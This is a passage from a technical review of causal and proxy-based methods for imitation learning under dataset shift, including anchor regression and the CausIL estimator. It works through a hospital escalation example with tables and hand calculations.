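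*A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) ranks three kinds of distribution that can stay stable under a shift: ordinary conditionals such as P(A | S), interventional distributions such as P(A | do(S)), and counterfactuals. An intervention is useful here because an interventional distribution can be stable when no conditional is. The hospital is such a case if the analyzer and the link between pressure and illness both change while P(U) does not.

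### The same rule with different accuracy

Suppose illness is either 0 or 1, and at low pressure the clinicians escalate exactly when it is 1. Illness is 1 for 40 percent of patients in the whole population, but for 70 percent of low-pressure patients in the training hospital. The state-only clone escalates at low pressure, while the interventional target does not. The table shows how often each policy agrees with the clinicians at low pressure in three hospitals, each with 40 percent of its patients ill.

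| Hospital | Ill patients at low pressure | Clone agrees | Interventional target agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Pressure unrelated to illness | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Ill patients get a drug that raises pressure | 20% | 20% | 80% |

The stability argument holds in this example, since the interventional target is the same in all three hospitals. But the target's accuracy, measured as agreement with the clinicians, ranges from 30 to 80 percent across them.

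The example also shows that the condition on d can't be relaxed. The target's lead is 60 − 40 = 20 points, and it disappears when the overall share of ill patients reaches 50 percent, where d is also 20 points.

### Agreement with the local clinicians

The state-only policy that agrees most often with a hospital's clinicians picks the action they choose most often for that hospital's own low-pressure patients. Bo and Ghassami describe the interventional target as the state-only policy that disagrees least with the expert, but this assumes that each patient's illness is a random draw from the whole population, which is true among low-pressure patients only in the middle row of the table. The interventional target is stable because it ignores the information pressure carries about illness, and ignoring that information lowers agreement by 40 percentage points in the training hospital.

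Their experiments score each policy by its agreement with the expert on test data. By that measure, no state-only policy can beat a state-only clone trained on enough data from the test site. The experiments compare the interventional target only with clones trained before the shift, so they do not show that this target is the best policy for the new site.

Scores from different sites are also hard to compare. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) gives an example in which a fixed policy moves to a new mix of situations. Its probabilities end up 0.042 nats (a unit of information) further from the expert's, but its log loss improves by 0.065 nats because the expert is more predictable in the new mix. A developer should therefore compare policies using scores from the same hospital.

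### Who would want which policy

A developer who has no data from the next hospital has to guess what low pressure will mean there. If pressure will have either the same link to illness as in training or no link, the clone is the better choice when the probability of the same link is above one third, since 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.5. If the alternative to the same link is the third hospital's, where the share is 20 percent, the probability must be above 60 percent. The interventional target is a good choice when there is a definite reason to expect the link to weaken or reverse, but it isn't always the cautious choice.

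A few local records can replace the guess. In the third hospital, the majority choice in nine independent low-pressure decisions would point to the better policy with 98 percent probability. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) analyze this kind of selection for linear regression in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* The number of labeled local examples needed to choose among candidate models is inversely proportional to the difference in their errors. If the candidates are nearly equal, no method can choose reliably, but a wrong choice adds little error. They also report that ordinary training often beats invariant models on realistic benchmarks, partly because the inputs with a stable relation to the outcome may predict it only weakly at a particular site.

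The interventional target suits someone who sets the state, or who expects something unrelated to illness to set it. Examples are the unit that sedates most of its patients and a researcher who wants to know how strongly clinicians respond to pressure itself. A hospital that wants to predict its own clinicians' decisions for its own patients should prefer its own conditional, and should normally condition on the lactate reading and, as Shao and colleagues do, the history as well.

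A stable policy sometimes loses nothing when judged by reward rather than by agreement with the expert. Tagor and colleagues construct a case in which the expert's action depends on a recorded variable and an unrecorded one. The unrecorded variable is unrelated to the wind and affects the reward only through the action. A policy that replaces this variable with suitable random choices earns the same average reward as the expert under every distribution of wind. The hospital case is different because the unrecorded variable, illness, affects the patient's outcome directly.

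A policy could also ignore the link between pressure and illness but still use the lactate reading. It would follow P(A | do(S = s), W = w), which averages the clinicians' rule over the distribution of illness given the lactate reading alone. In the earlier Gaussian example, this policy escalates when s + w/2 ≥ 1.

| Setting | Interventional target disagrees with clinicians | Same, but with the reading |
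|---|---|---|
| As in training | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| Link reversed | 18.2% | 13.4% |
| Sensor noise variance 4 | 11.3% | about 15% |

The reading helps in the first two settings and hurts in the third, so the better version depends on whether the sensor or the link is more likely to change.

### When the population itself changes

In the two-value example, the interventional target for a new hospital where 55 percent of patients are ill is to escalate, so a target estimated from the first hospital's records would be wrong there.

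Some methods for prediction models deal with this change by targeting the new site's own conditional. In *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) show that the best predictor for a new site can be recovered without any labels from it. Their method needs unlabeled data from the new site and, from the old site, a proxy for the hidden group and a "concept", a recorded variable through which the inputs affect the outcome. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows that data from several source sites can replace the concept. For a cloned policy, the unlabeled data would be the second hospital's vital signs without its clinicians' decisions.

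The proxy usually has to distinguish all the hidden groups. For example, a lactate flag that is only high or low can't separate three levels of illness. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) relaxes this requirement by working with classes of hidden values instead of recovering each value. All three methods assume that the change is in the distribution of the hidden variable, so a new analyzer with a different P(W | U) would need separate treatment.

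### Anchor regression

A developer may expect the next hospital to differ from the training data, but only by a limited amount. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, propose a method for this situation. An anchor is a recorded variable that causes differences in the data but has no causes within the model, for example which hospital a record came from. The residual is the clinicians' action minus the policy's. With hospitals as anchors, the method minimizes

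average variance of the residual within hospitals + γ × average squared mean residual of the hospitals.

The mean residual is how much the policy systematically underdoses or overdoses at one hospital. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is least squares. With γ = 0, the method uses only differences between patients within each hospital. As γ grows, it penalizes systematic underdosing or overdosing at any hospital more heavily.

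In hospital terms, their worked example has a vital sign X, a hidden illness H and an infusion rate Y:

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise.

A is +1 in one hospital and −1 in the other, and illness H and both noises have mean 0 and variance 1. The clinicians' direct response to the vital sign X is 1, but least squares gives 1.67 because a high X also indicates illness. For a general γ, the coefficient is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), which falls toward 1 as γ grows. That limit is the interventional target for a continuous action, since illness averages zero when X is set from outside. Raising γ therefore moves the policy gradually from the clone to the interventional target.

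Suppose a third hospital shifts X by t instead of by ±1. A rule with coefficient b then has a mean squared error of

(1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

| Rule | Coefficient | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 1.8 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

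The causal rule beats least squares only when the shift is more than twice as large as those in the training data, and beats γ = 5 only when it is about 3.5 times as large. For linear models, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the quantity the method minimizes equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts in the directions seen in training, up to √γ times their size. A developer who expects shifts no more than twice as large as those in training should therefore choose γ = 4. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (Bühlmann and Ćevid, 2020) similarly describes the causal coefficient as the rule with the smallest worst-case error over a suitable class of distributions.

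If the hospitals differ instead in how ill their patients are, A shifts H rather than X, and the equations are otherwise unchanged. A rule with coefficient 1 then has an error of 5 + 4t², which exceeds the least-squares error of 3.22 + 0.44t² for every t. As γ grows, the coefficient rises toward 3, where the error stays at 5 for any shift. To handle a sicker population, the policy has to rely more on the vital sign as an indicator of illness, whereas the interventional target relies on it less. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report a similar example in which the direct causal effect performs worse than least squares at every size of shift. A developer who chooses the interventional target for its robustness therefore gets protection against a changed link between pressure and illness, but less protection against a change in how ill patients are.

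### Anchors measured with noise

Illness is hidden, so it cannot serve as an anchor directly. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, replace the anchor A with a noisy proxy W. They minimize

mean squared error + λ × the part of the squared error that W can predict,

where λ corresponds to γ − 1. With a single anchor and proxy, and R for the residual, the penalty is λ × Cov(R, W)²/Var(W). Noise in W leaves the covariance unchanged but increases the variance, so the penalty shrinks by the reliability ratio ρ. This is the same mechanism that reduced the clone's response to 0.8G in the infusion example.

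If A has a variance of 1 in training, an exactly measured anchor protects against shifts with a mean square of up to 1 + λ. A proxy with reliability ratio ρ protects only up to 1 + λρ, so a very noisy proxy gives hardly more protection than least squares. With λ = 4, the limit falls from 5 to 4.2 when ρ is 0.8, and to 2.6 when ρ is 0.4.

Dividing λ by ρ would fix this, but ρ cannot be estimated from the training data alone. With a second proxy Z whose errors are independent, the penalty becomes λ × Cov(R, W) × Cov(R, Z)/Cov(W, Z). No term in it contains the noise, and the limit returns to 1 + λ. If there are several anchors and some proxies are noisier than others, no single change to λ restores the right protection in every direction. In a simulation with one poorly measured anchor, the single-proxy method put more weight on inputs that were effects of the outcome, while the two-proxy method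 put more weight on its causes.

In the hospital example, this version protects against a change in how ill patients are, which the interventional target handles poorly. It uses lactate only during training, so a new analyzer in the second hospital would not affect the policy. However, the theory requires that nothing in the model cause the anchor, and treatment changes how ill a patient is.

Oberst and colleagues argue that full invariance may not be desirable, since a fully invariant model can perform poorly when the new site is similar to the old one. If a developer knows roughly how the anchor will change, the targeted version that Oberst and colleagues propose minimizes the error for that change instead of for the worst case. They tested the proxy method and the targeted version on air pollution in five Chinese cities, holding out one season at a time and using temperature as the proxy.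 In 11 of 20 tests, cross-validation chose λ = 0, which is least squares. In the other nine, the average squared error was 0.537 for least squares, 0.531 for the proxy method and 0.525 for the targeted version, which received the mean and variance of temperature in the held-out season. The two methods reduced the error by only about 1 and 2 percent.

### Results from intensive care, and work on policies

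Gains in intensive care are similarly modest. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) used data from 400,000 patients in nine databases, with the database as the anchor. They predicted laboratory values and organ failure, not clinicians' actions. For creatinine, a marker of kidney function, the best values of γ lowered the squared error at several new sites by about 1 to 3 percent. For some databases, that gain was about as large as the gain from doubling the number of local patients available for training. But at a children's hospital in China, the site least like the others, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients performed as well as the one trained on all the external data.

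Cross-validation across the six main databases usually picked a γ between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most dissimilar sites. Anchor regression still helped when Londschien and colleagues used diagnosis codes as anchors, even though staff assign these codes at the end of a stay and the theory excludes such anchors. This is mildly encouraging for using illness as an anchor.

A large γ is also an inefficient way to protect against a rare kind of hospital, because it makes the policy more conservative in every direction. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) averages the squared mean residual over only the worst fraction of sites instead of all of them. In one example, 90 percent of the data have small shifts in one direction and 10 percent have shifts three times as large in another. Ordinary anchor regression needs γ of at least 10 to cover the rare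 shifts, while the new method covers them with γ = 1 when it averages over the worst tenth.

No published work appears to apply anchor regression or its proxy version to a cloned policy. The calculation would be simple, with the expert's action as the outcome, and Londschien and colleagues already have a version for yes-or-no outcomes. But the guarantee would be narrower than for a prediction model, because it would not cover the states that a policy reaches through its own actions.

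The closest work on imitation is *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023). In adversarial imitation, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's, and the policy learns to produce behavior that the network can't distinguish. Ovinnikov and Buhmann add a penalty for spurious correlations that vary across the expert data, and test it on simulated walking robots. Adversarial imitation requires the policy to act during training, which can't be allowed in an intensive care unit.

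Other methods for learning robust policies need recorded outcomes. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) maximizes a policy's worst-case value, which it estimates from the results of past treatment. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) allow a policy to use only inputs whose relation to the reward stays the same across environments. In their motivating example, one input's link to the hidden variable changes sign, as in the reversed-link case. They prove that the best invariant policy gets at least as much reward in every environment as any policy that always takes the same action.

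The interventional target has no such guarantee, and in the reversed-link case it did worse than never escalating. It keeps blood pressure as an input, whereas the rule of Saengkyongam and colleagues would exclude it in that case if agreement with the clinicians were the reward, because the relation between blood pressure and the clinicians' decisions changes. Saengkyongam and colleagues also prove that their invariant policy has the best worst-case performance of all policies, but only if the possible environments include ones where the unstable inputs have no link to the hidden variable. They note that under milder shifts, a policy that uses the unstable inputs can be better in every environment.

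## Recovering the interventional target from two noisy proxies

To calculate the interventional target, a developer needs to know how clinicians respond at each level of illness and how common each level is. The hospital's database contains neither. Bo and Ghassami propose a method, CausIL, that uses two proxies the database does contain, the lactate reading and the vital signs from an hour earlier. Both depend on illness, and under certain assumptions they are enough to work out how clinicians respond to low pressure itself.

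The idea comes from proximal causal inference, which estimates the effect of a treatment when a common cause of treatment and outcome is hidden but related to other variables that are measured. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) derived the formula that CausIL uses. Unlike earlier methods, it does not require knowing or estimating the measurement mechanism P(W | U). *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to treatments that change over time. In one of its examples, doctors used CD4 cell counts when deciding whether to start HIV treatment. The count is an error-prone measurement of the patient's immune system at one moment, while the disease's progression depends on the immune system itself.

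The method needs two proxies. The first may influence the treatment, but it is linked to the outcome only through the treatment and the hidden cause. The second may influence the outcome, but it is linked to the treatment only through the hidden cause. In CausIL, the current state is the treatment and the expert's action is the outcome.

| Role | Treatment study | CausIL in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
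| What someone sets from outside | treatment | current vital signs, Sₜ |
| What responds | patient's outcome | clinicians' action, Aₜ |
| Hidden common cause | state of the immune system | illness, Uₜ₋₁ |
| Treatment-inducing proxy, Z | CD4 count | previous vital signs, Sₜ₋₁ |
| Outcome-inducing proxy, W | score on a test of memory and thinking | lactate reading, Wₜ₋₁ |

CausIL builds on *Proximal Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Studies* (2021), which covers studies that follow patients over several visits and measure one outcome at the end. That method needs two separate proxies for the hidden cause at each visit. In its methotrexate example, the proxies are the number of tender joints and a health questionnaire. CausIL needs only one extra measurement, because it uses the vital signs at two different times.

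### The calculation by hand

In the two-value example from the previous section, clinicians escalate at low pressure exactly when illness is 1. Illness is 1 in 40 percent of all hours and 70 percent of low-pressure hours. Suppose lactate is high in 80 percent of the hours with illness and 10 percent of those without, and that half of the low-pressure hours follow a normal-pressure hour and half follow another low-pressure hour.

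| Hours | Illness (not recorded) | High lactate | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure now, normal an hour ago | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Low pressure now and an hour ago | 90% | 73% | 90% |
| All hours | 40% | 38% | unknown if pressure were set to low |

The 45 percent is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, and the other lactate figures follow in the same way. CausIL looks for a weighted mixture of the two low-pressure groups that has the same lactate rate as the whole hospital. The weights a and b must satisfy

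a + b = 1 and 0.45a + 0.73b = 0.38,

which gives a = 1.25 and b = −0.25. Applying the same weights to the escalation column gives

1.25 × 0.50 − 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.40.

The calculation gives the true share of illness and so recovers the interventional target, whereas the state-only clone is fitted to an escalation rate of 70 percent.

This works because the lactate rate is linear in the share of ill patients, at 0.1 + 0.7 × share. A mixture with the hospital's lactate rate therefore also has the hospital's share of ill patients, and the developer does not need to know the 0.1 or the 0.7. One weight is negative because both low-pressure groups are sicker than the hospital as a whole, so the calculation has to extrapolate beyond the healthier group.

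### The general formula

With more categories, the weights come from inverting a matrix:

P(A | do(s)) = P(A | Z, s) × P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ × P(W).

The matrix P(W | Z, s) has one row for each reading and one column for each previous state. P(A | Z, s) has the same columns and one row for each action. P(W) lists how common each reading is in the whole record. The product of the formula's last two factors, P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ P(W), is the list of weights that the hand calculation found by solving two equations. The derivation has four steps, each with its own assumption.

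1. P(A | z, s) = Σ P(A | u, s) P(u | z, s), summed over the levels of illness u. This requires the previous vital signs to have no bearing on the decision once the current vital signs and the illness are given.
2. P(W | z, s) = Σ P(W | u) P(u | z, s). This requires the error in the lactate reading to be unrelated to the current and previous vital signs.
3. Choose weights q(z) so that Σ q(z) P(W | z, s) = P(W). If the matrix is invertible and neither proxy has fewer categories than U, the same weights also satisfy Σ q(z) P(u | z, s) = P(u).
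4. Apply the weights to the actions. The result is Σ P(A | u, s) P(u), which equals P(A | do(s)) if equally ill patients would get the same response whether someone set their pressure or it fell by itself.

The measurement mechanism P(W | U) appears in the second step but not in the final formula. So the sensor's noise, offset and gain can all be unknown, as long as they stay the same throughout the training record. A hospital that replaced its analyzer halfway through could still use the formula if the replacement was unrelated to the patients, but not if the new analyzer went only to a ward where pressures are usually low.

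### How weak proxies magnify errors

The formula is exact when the probabilities are exact, but a developer has to estimate them. If the estimate of the overall lactate rate is off by 0.03, the answer in the example moves by 0.03/0.7, or about 0.04, and the policy still chooses not to escalate.

Now suppose that lactate is high in only 20 percent of the hours with illness instead of 80 percent. The three lactate rates become 15, 19 and 14 percent, the weights are still 1.25 and −0.25, and the exact answer is still 0.40. But an error of 0.03 in the overall rate now moves the answer by 0.03/0.1 = 0.30, which in the worse direction takes it to the clone's 0.70. An error in one of the group rates can change the answer even more. If the sample gave 18 percent instead of 15 for the first group, the formula would return −1.1, which is impossible for a probability.

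A weak link between illness and the previous state causes a different problem, which is that it magnifies errors in the groups' escalation rates. If illness were present in 65 and 75 percent of the two groups instead of 50 and 90, the weights would be 3.5 and −2.5. An error of 0.03 in the first group's escalation rate would then move the answer by 0.105 instead of 0.0375.

Suppose low pressure occurs in a fifth of all hours and the hours are independent. For a standard error of 0.05, the clone needs 84 low-pressure hours, while CausIL's formula needs about 330 with the original sensor and about 15,000 with the weak one.

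Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies*, measure the strength of a pair of proxies by the smallest singular value of a matrix that relates them. This value is the shortest length to which the matrix can shrink a vector of length 1. For the joint probabilities of Z and W at low pressure, it falls from 0.14 with the original sensor to 0.017 with the weak one. They prove that, under some other conditions, estimation bias becomes negligible if the proxies' strength is large compared with one over the square root of the sample size. As a rough guide, the number of low-pressure hours should be far above 50 with the original sensor and far above 3,600 with the weak one.

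The usual remedy is regularization, which penalizes large coefficients. This stabilizes the estimate but introduces its own bias. Weak proxies can also make an analysis look more certain than it is. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a standard method's 95 percent confidence bands contained the true treatment effects only 68 to 89 percent of the time.

### Continuous readings and the bridge function

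Real lactate readings are numbers, not just high or low. If everything follows straight lines, two regressions are enough. Suppose clinicians set an infusion rate of s + 2u, and patients with current vital sign s and previous vital sign z have an average illness of 0.6s + 0.5z. Regressing the lactate reading on s and z gives 0.6s + 0.5z, because pure noise averages out. Regressing the infusion rate on the same two inputs gives

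s + 2 × (0.6s + 0.5z) = 2.2s + 1.0z.

Dividing the coefficients of z shows that the rate rises by 1.0/0.5 = 2 for each unit of expected lactate. Illness therefore accounts for 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 of the 2.2, and the remaining 1.0 is the clinicians' direct response to the vital sign. A lactate sensor with the wrong gain would multiply both lactate coefficients by the same factor, and that factor would cancel.

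Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues call this proximal two-stage least squares. It replaces the noisy reading with its prediction from s and z. In the earlier infusion example, a clone that used the raw reading treated part of the response to illness as a response to the vital sign, an error the two-stage version corrects.

For relationships that are not straight lines, CausIL estimates a bridge function hₐ(w, s) for each action a. The bridge function must satisfy

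P(A = a | z, s) = ∫ hₐ(w, s) p(w | z, s) dw

for every previous state z. Averaging it over all readings in the record then gives the interventional probability:

P(A = a | do(s)) = ∫ hₐ(w, s) p(w) dw.

In the two-value example, the bridge function for escalation is −1/7 for a low reading and 9/7 for a high one. It averages 0 among patients without illness, who have a high reading 10 percent of the time, and 1 among patients with illness. Its average therefore matches the clinicians' response at each level of illness, even though its individual values are not probabilities. Over all readings, the average is 0.62 × (−1/7) + 0.38 × 9/7 = 0.40. With the weak sensor, the values would be −1 and 9, so a few chance high readings could change the average a lot.

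The first equation is a Fredholm integral equation of the first kind, which is unstable to solve. Averaging over p(w | z, s) smooths out differences between candidate bridge functions, so two very different functions can fit the data almost equally well.

### The minimax estimator

The bridge function has to make the average residual zero for each combination of *previous state* and current state. Ordinary regression of the action on w and s would not find it, because regression, like a clone, makes the average residual zero for each combination of *reading* and current state.

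For this, CausIL adapts a method from Ghassami, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Kernel Machine Learning for a Class of Doubly Robust Functionals*. Let r be the residual, which is 1 minus h if the expert took action a and 0 minus h otherwise. A second function q(z, s) searches for places where the residual does not average zero, and h is chosen to leave it as little to find as possible:

minimize over h the maximum over q of E[r × q − q²].

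If the residual averages m for some z and s, the maximum is m²/4, reached at q = m/2. The method therefore minimizes the average of m²/4, which is zero exactly when h solves the integral equation. Ghassami and colleagues explain that without the q² term, q could grow without limit wherever m was not exactly zero, so an almost correct h would look as bad as a useless one.

CausIL also penalizes h and q for being too irregular, with strengths λ_H and λ_Q. It represents both functions with kernels, which measure how similar two records are. Under this representation the problem has a closed-form solution. For N records,

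Γ = ¼ K_Q (K_Q/N + λ_Q I)⁻¹

α = (K_H Γ K_H + N² λ_H K_H)⁺ K_H Γ y.

K_H contains the similarity between the (W, S) values of every pair of records, and K_Q does the same for (Z, S). I is the identity matrix, and y is a list with a 1 wherever the expert took action a. The sign ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that don't have one. The bridge function at (w, s) is the sum of that point's similarities to all the records, weighted by α.

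The solution needs no iterative training, but its matrices become very large. A year of hourly records from a ten-bed unit has 87,600 rows, so each matrix has 7.7 billion entries and takes about 61 gigabytes in double precision.

The original method by Ghassami and colleagues also estimates a second bridge function, which depends on Z and plays the same role as the weights 1.25 and −0.25. Combining the two functions leaves a bias that depends on the product of their estimation errors, so the bias is small if either error is small. In simulations with 800 to 3,200 records, the combined estimator did better than either single-bridge version at every sample size. CausIL uses only the bridge function in W, so it lacks this protection.

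Ghassami and colleagues also applied their method to 5,735 intensive-care patients to estimate how placing a catheter in the right side of the heart affects survival time over 30 days. The combined estimate was a loss of 1.70 days (95 percent interval 1.22 to 2.17), and the two single-bridge estimates were losses of 1.76 and 1.59 days. They take this agreement as support for their modeling assumptions. The agreement gives some reassurance about the fitted bridge functions but none about the proxies, since all three estimates rely on the same proxies.

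### How the assumptions can fail on a ward

Researchers can check only some of these assumptions. Miao and colleagues note that the matrix P(W | Z, s) involves only recorded variables, so researchers can use data to check whether it is invertible. But Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues point out that no data can test whether the proxies are independent given the hidden cause. *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) still assumes the same independence conditions. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) explains that proxies that violate them generally bias the estimate.

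Sensor error can depend on the patient's state. When a patient's pressure drops, nurses are busy at the bedside and the blood sample may wait longer, which raises its lactate. Suppose lactate is high at low pressure in 90 percent of hours with illness and 30 percent of hours without, while the original 80 and 10 percent apply at other pressures. If low pressure again makes up a fifth of all hours, the formula gives 0.18 instead of 0.40. Missing readings could cause a similar problem. *Sepsis Detection Using Missingness Information* (Aguet, Van Zaen and Lemay, 2019) uses the same intensive-care data as Bo and Ghassami and reports that the pattern of missing values contains information about the patient's health.

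Recovery requires **positivity**, which means that every level of illness must sometimes occur at every value of the vital signs. If staff give all severely ill patients a drug that keeps their blood pressure up, the record has no examples of how clinicians respond to severe illness at low pressure. In the discrete version, the matrix then loses rank, which a developer can detect if they know the number of illness levels. The kernel version would extrapolate from other patients with no such warning.

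**Proxies with too few categories.** *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) gives the sensor's part of this requirement as two conditions. The proxy must have at least as many values as the hidden cause, and the probabilities of its readings at the different levels must be linearly independent. A matrix can be invertible even if the proxies are too coarse. In the earlier three-level example, illness is mild, moderate and severe in 60, 30 and 10 percent of hours, and lactate is only high or low. Suppose the previous pressure splits the low-pressure hours into two equal groups, with illness shares of 50, 40 and 10 percent in one and 10, 50 and 40 percent in the other. The two-by-two matrix is invertible, but the formula gives probabilities of 55, 39 and 6 percent for the three actions instead of 60, 30 and 10. The chosen action is the same in this case, but more data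 would not remove the error in the probabilities.

CausIL assumes that the decision depends on illness an hour ago, but a clinician at the bedside can see and respond to how ill the patient is now. The previous vital signs and the lactate reading both reflect the earlier illness, so they remain related even among patients who are equally ill now. The second step of the derivation therefore fails, though the error may be small if illness changes slowly.

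*Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026) lists the ordinary causal assumptions that proxy methods retain, including consistency and no interference between individuals. Consistency means that clinicians respond to a pressure someone has set as they would if it had arisen naturally. They probably won't respond the same way if they know that a sedative caused the drop. This weakens the case for using the interventional target in a unit that sedates most of its patients, unless the observed state includes the sedative. Interference can occur when one nurse cares for two patients, because a crisis with one delays the response to the other.

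It is less of a problem if clinicians look at the lactate value. An outcome-inducing proxy is allowed to influence the outcome, so the formula still gives the correct P(A | do(s)) when decisions depend on the reading as well as on the illness. But the target then depends on the analyzer through those decisions, so it changes when the analyzer changes.

### The four-valued simulation

Bo and Ghassami first tested CausIL in the four-category simulation described earlier. They trained on 100 to 1,000 cases and tested on another 1,000. Their error measure was twice the share of actions that differed from the expert's. They report that CausIL was robust to a changed sensor and more stable than the clones when the dynamics changed.

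The published settings make this weak evidence for the method. The expert's action always equals the hidden context, and the simulation treats the four contexts symmetrically, so each occurs 25 percent of the time in the long run. Each action therefore has a probability of 25 percent under do(s), and the interventional target is a four-way tie. A policy that learns nothing and always takes the same action would have an average loss of 1.5 with any sensor. A state-and-measurement clone with plenty of data would do much better before any shift, because the reading matches the context 60 percent of the time and simply repeating it gives a loss of 0.80.

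The proxies are also too weak for samples of this size. Knowing the previous state raises the probability of the matching context only from 25 to about 29 percent. After sensor noise, this leaves a difference of about 2.5 percentage points between the columns of the matrix that CausIL has to invert. With 1,000 cases spread over 16 combinations of current and previous state, each entry has a standard error of about 5.5 points. Even if one action had been the clear target, CausIL would have had little chance of finding it reliably.

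### The intensive-care data

The hospital case comes from the other experiment, in which lactate is the hidden context and the clinicians are simulated. The vital signs come from the PhysioNet Challenge 2019, a competition on detecting sepsis early, which *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes. Bo and Ghassami filled gaps in the vital signs and lactate values by fitting smooth curves to each patient's record. They divided each vital sign into two or three ranges, which allows 216 combinations, and lactate into a lower and a higher class. They also generated two noisy, three-valued readings of the lactate class, but they do not explain what the second one was for.

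In the reported results, the state-and-measurement clone got sharply worse when the sensor changed, both clones got worse when the population changed, and CausIL had lower error and stayed stable across training set sizes.

The sensor test reverses the sign of every parameter in the measurement mechanism, so the reading that had been most likely for a given lactate class becomes the least likely. This is much harsher than the offsets and gains found in comparisons of real analyzers, and closer to a database swapping its codes for high and low. Any policy that relies on the reading will fail this test. CausIL and the state-only clone don't use the reading after training, so changing only the sensor can't change their error. The test gives no reason to prefer CausIL to the state-only clone.

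The changed test population includes only hours with lactate in the top tenth, from patients who had been in intensive care for at least 12 hours. This selection changes P(U), so the argument that the interventional target is stable does not apply. If half the training hours and all the test hours were in the higher class, the absolute changes in P(U) would sum to 1.0, far too large for the earlier bound to guarantee anything.

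With only two lactate classes, the interventional target in each state is the simulated clinicians' response to whichever class is more common in training. The target matches the clinicians in practically every test hour if that was the higher class, but is wrong wherever lactate affects the decision if it was the lower one. The paper doesn't report which class was more common, so CausIL's lower error in this test could come from where Bo and Ghassami divided the lactate values.

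The experiments support the warning against relying on a reading whose meaning may change, but the evidence that CausIL recovers its target is mainly mathematical and depends on the assumptions above. A direct experimental test would be simple, because in a simulation researchers know the hidden context and can calculate P(A | do(s)) exactly. They could use an expert whose most frequent action differs between states and compare CausIL's estimated probabilities with the true ones. It would also be useful to add a stress test from *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (2026), in which the proxies gradually lose their information about the hidden cause while the true effects stay fixed.

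## Methods that use sensor knowledge, history or a causal graph

CausIL can work without the sensor's error rates because it uses the previous vital signs as a second proxy. Other methods need only a single measurement or none, but the developer has to know how the sensors err, how long a disturbance lasts, or which variables cause which.

### Known sensors

*Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) distinguishes three sets of sensors. The demonstrator's sensors supply the observations the expert acts on, the recorder's supply the training data, and the learner's supply the cloned policy's inputs. In the hospital example, these are the clinicians' own senses and monitors, the first hospital's database, and the second hospital's data feed.

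Their main example is a drone that films a highway from above. A car in the slow lane switches on its indicator before it pulls out, and the driver coming up behind slows down exactly when the indicator is on. The footage doesn't show the indicator, but it does show that the slower car never pulls out in front of an accelerating one. A learner that mistakes this association for an effect will conclude that accelerating keeps the other car in its lane. A clone instead accelerates or brakes at random, because drivers did both in scenes that look identical from above. As a result, it sometimes accelerates toward a car that is signaling.

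The method requires the probability of each recorded reading for each value of what the demonstrator saw. In the notation used so far, every reading w and action a give one equation:

P(a, W = w) = Σ P(W = w | U = u) × P(a, U = u), summed over u.

The left side comes from the recorded data, the sensor's probabilities are known, and the unknowns are the values of P(a, U = u). Dividing each P(a, U = u) by the sum over all actions for the same u gives the expert's rule, P(a | U = u).

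In the two-value example from the previous section, illness is present in 70 percent of low-pressure hours, and the clinicians escalate in exactly those hours. Lactate is high in 80 percent of hours with illness and 10 percent of hours without. The record therefore contains escalation with a high reading in 56 percent of low-pressure hours and escalation with a low reading in 14 percent. If x is the share of hours with escalation and illness, and y the share with escalation but no illness, then

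0.8x + 0.1y = 0.56 and 0.2x + 0.9y = 0.14.

The solution is x = 0.70 and y = 0. The same calculation for the hours without escalation gives 0 with illness and 0.30 without illness, so the clinicians escalate for every ill patient and nobody else.

This is more than CausIL recovers. From the overall lactate rate of 38 percent, the developer can also work out that 40 percent of all hours involve illness, and then calculate the interventional target, or the best response to a new analyzer with known error rates. Etesami and Geiger prove that if the learner's sensors match the demonstrator's, the best imitation is the expert's rule. That result doesn't apply directly to the hospital's policy, because the policy's inputs don't capture illness the way a clinician's observations do.

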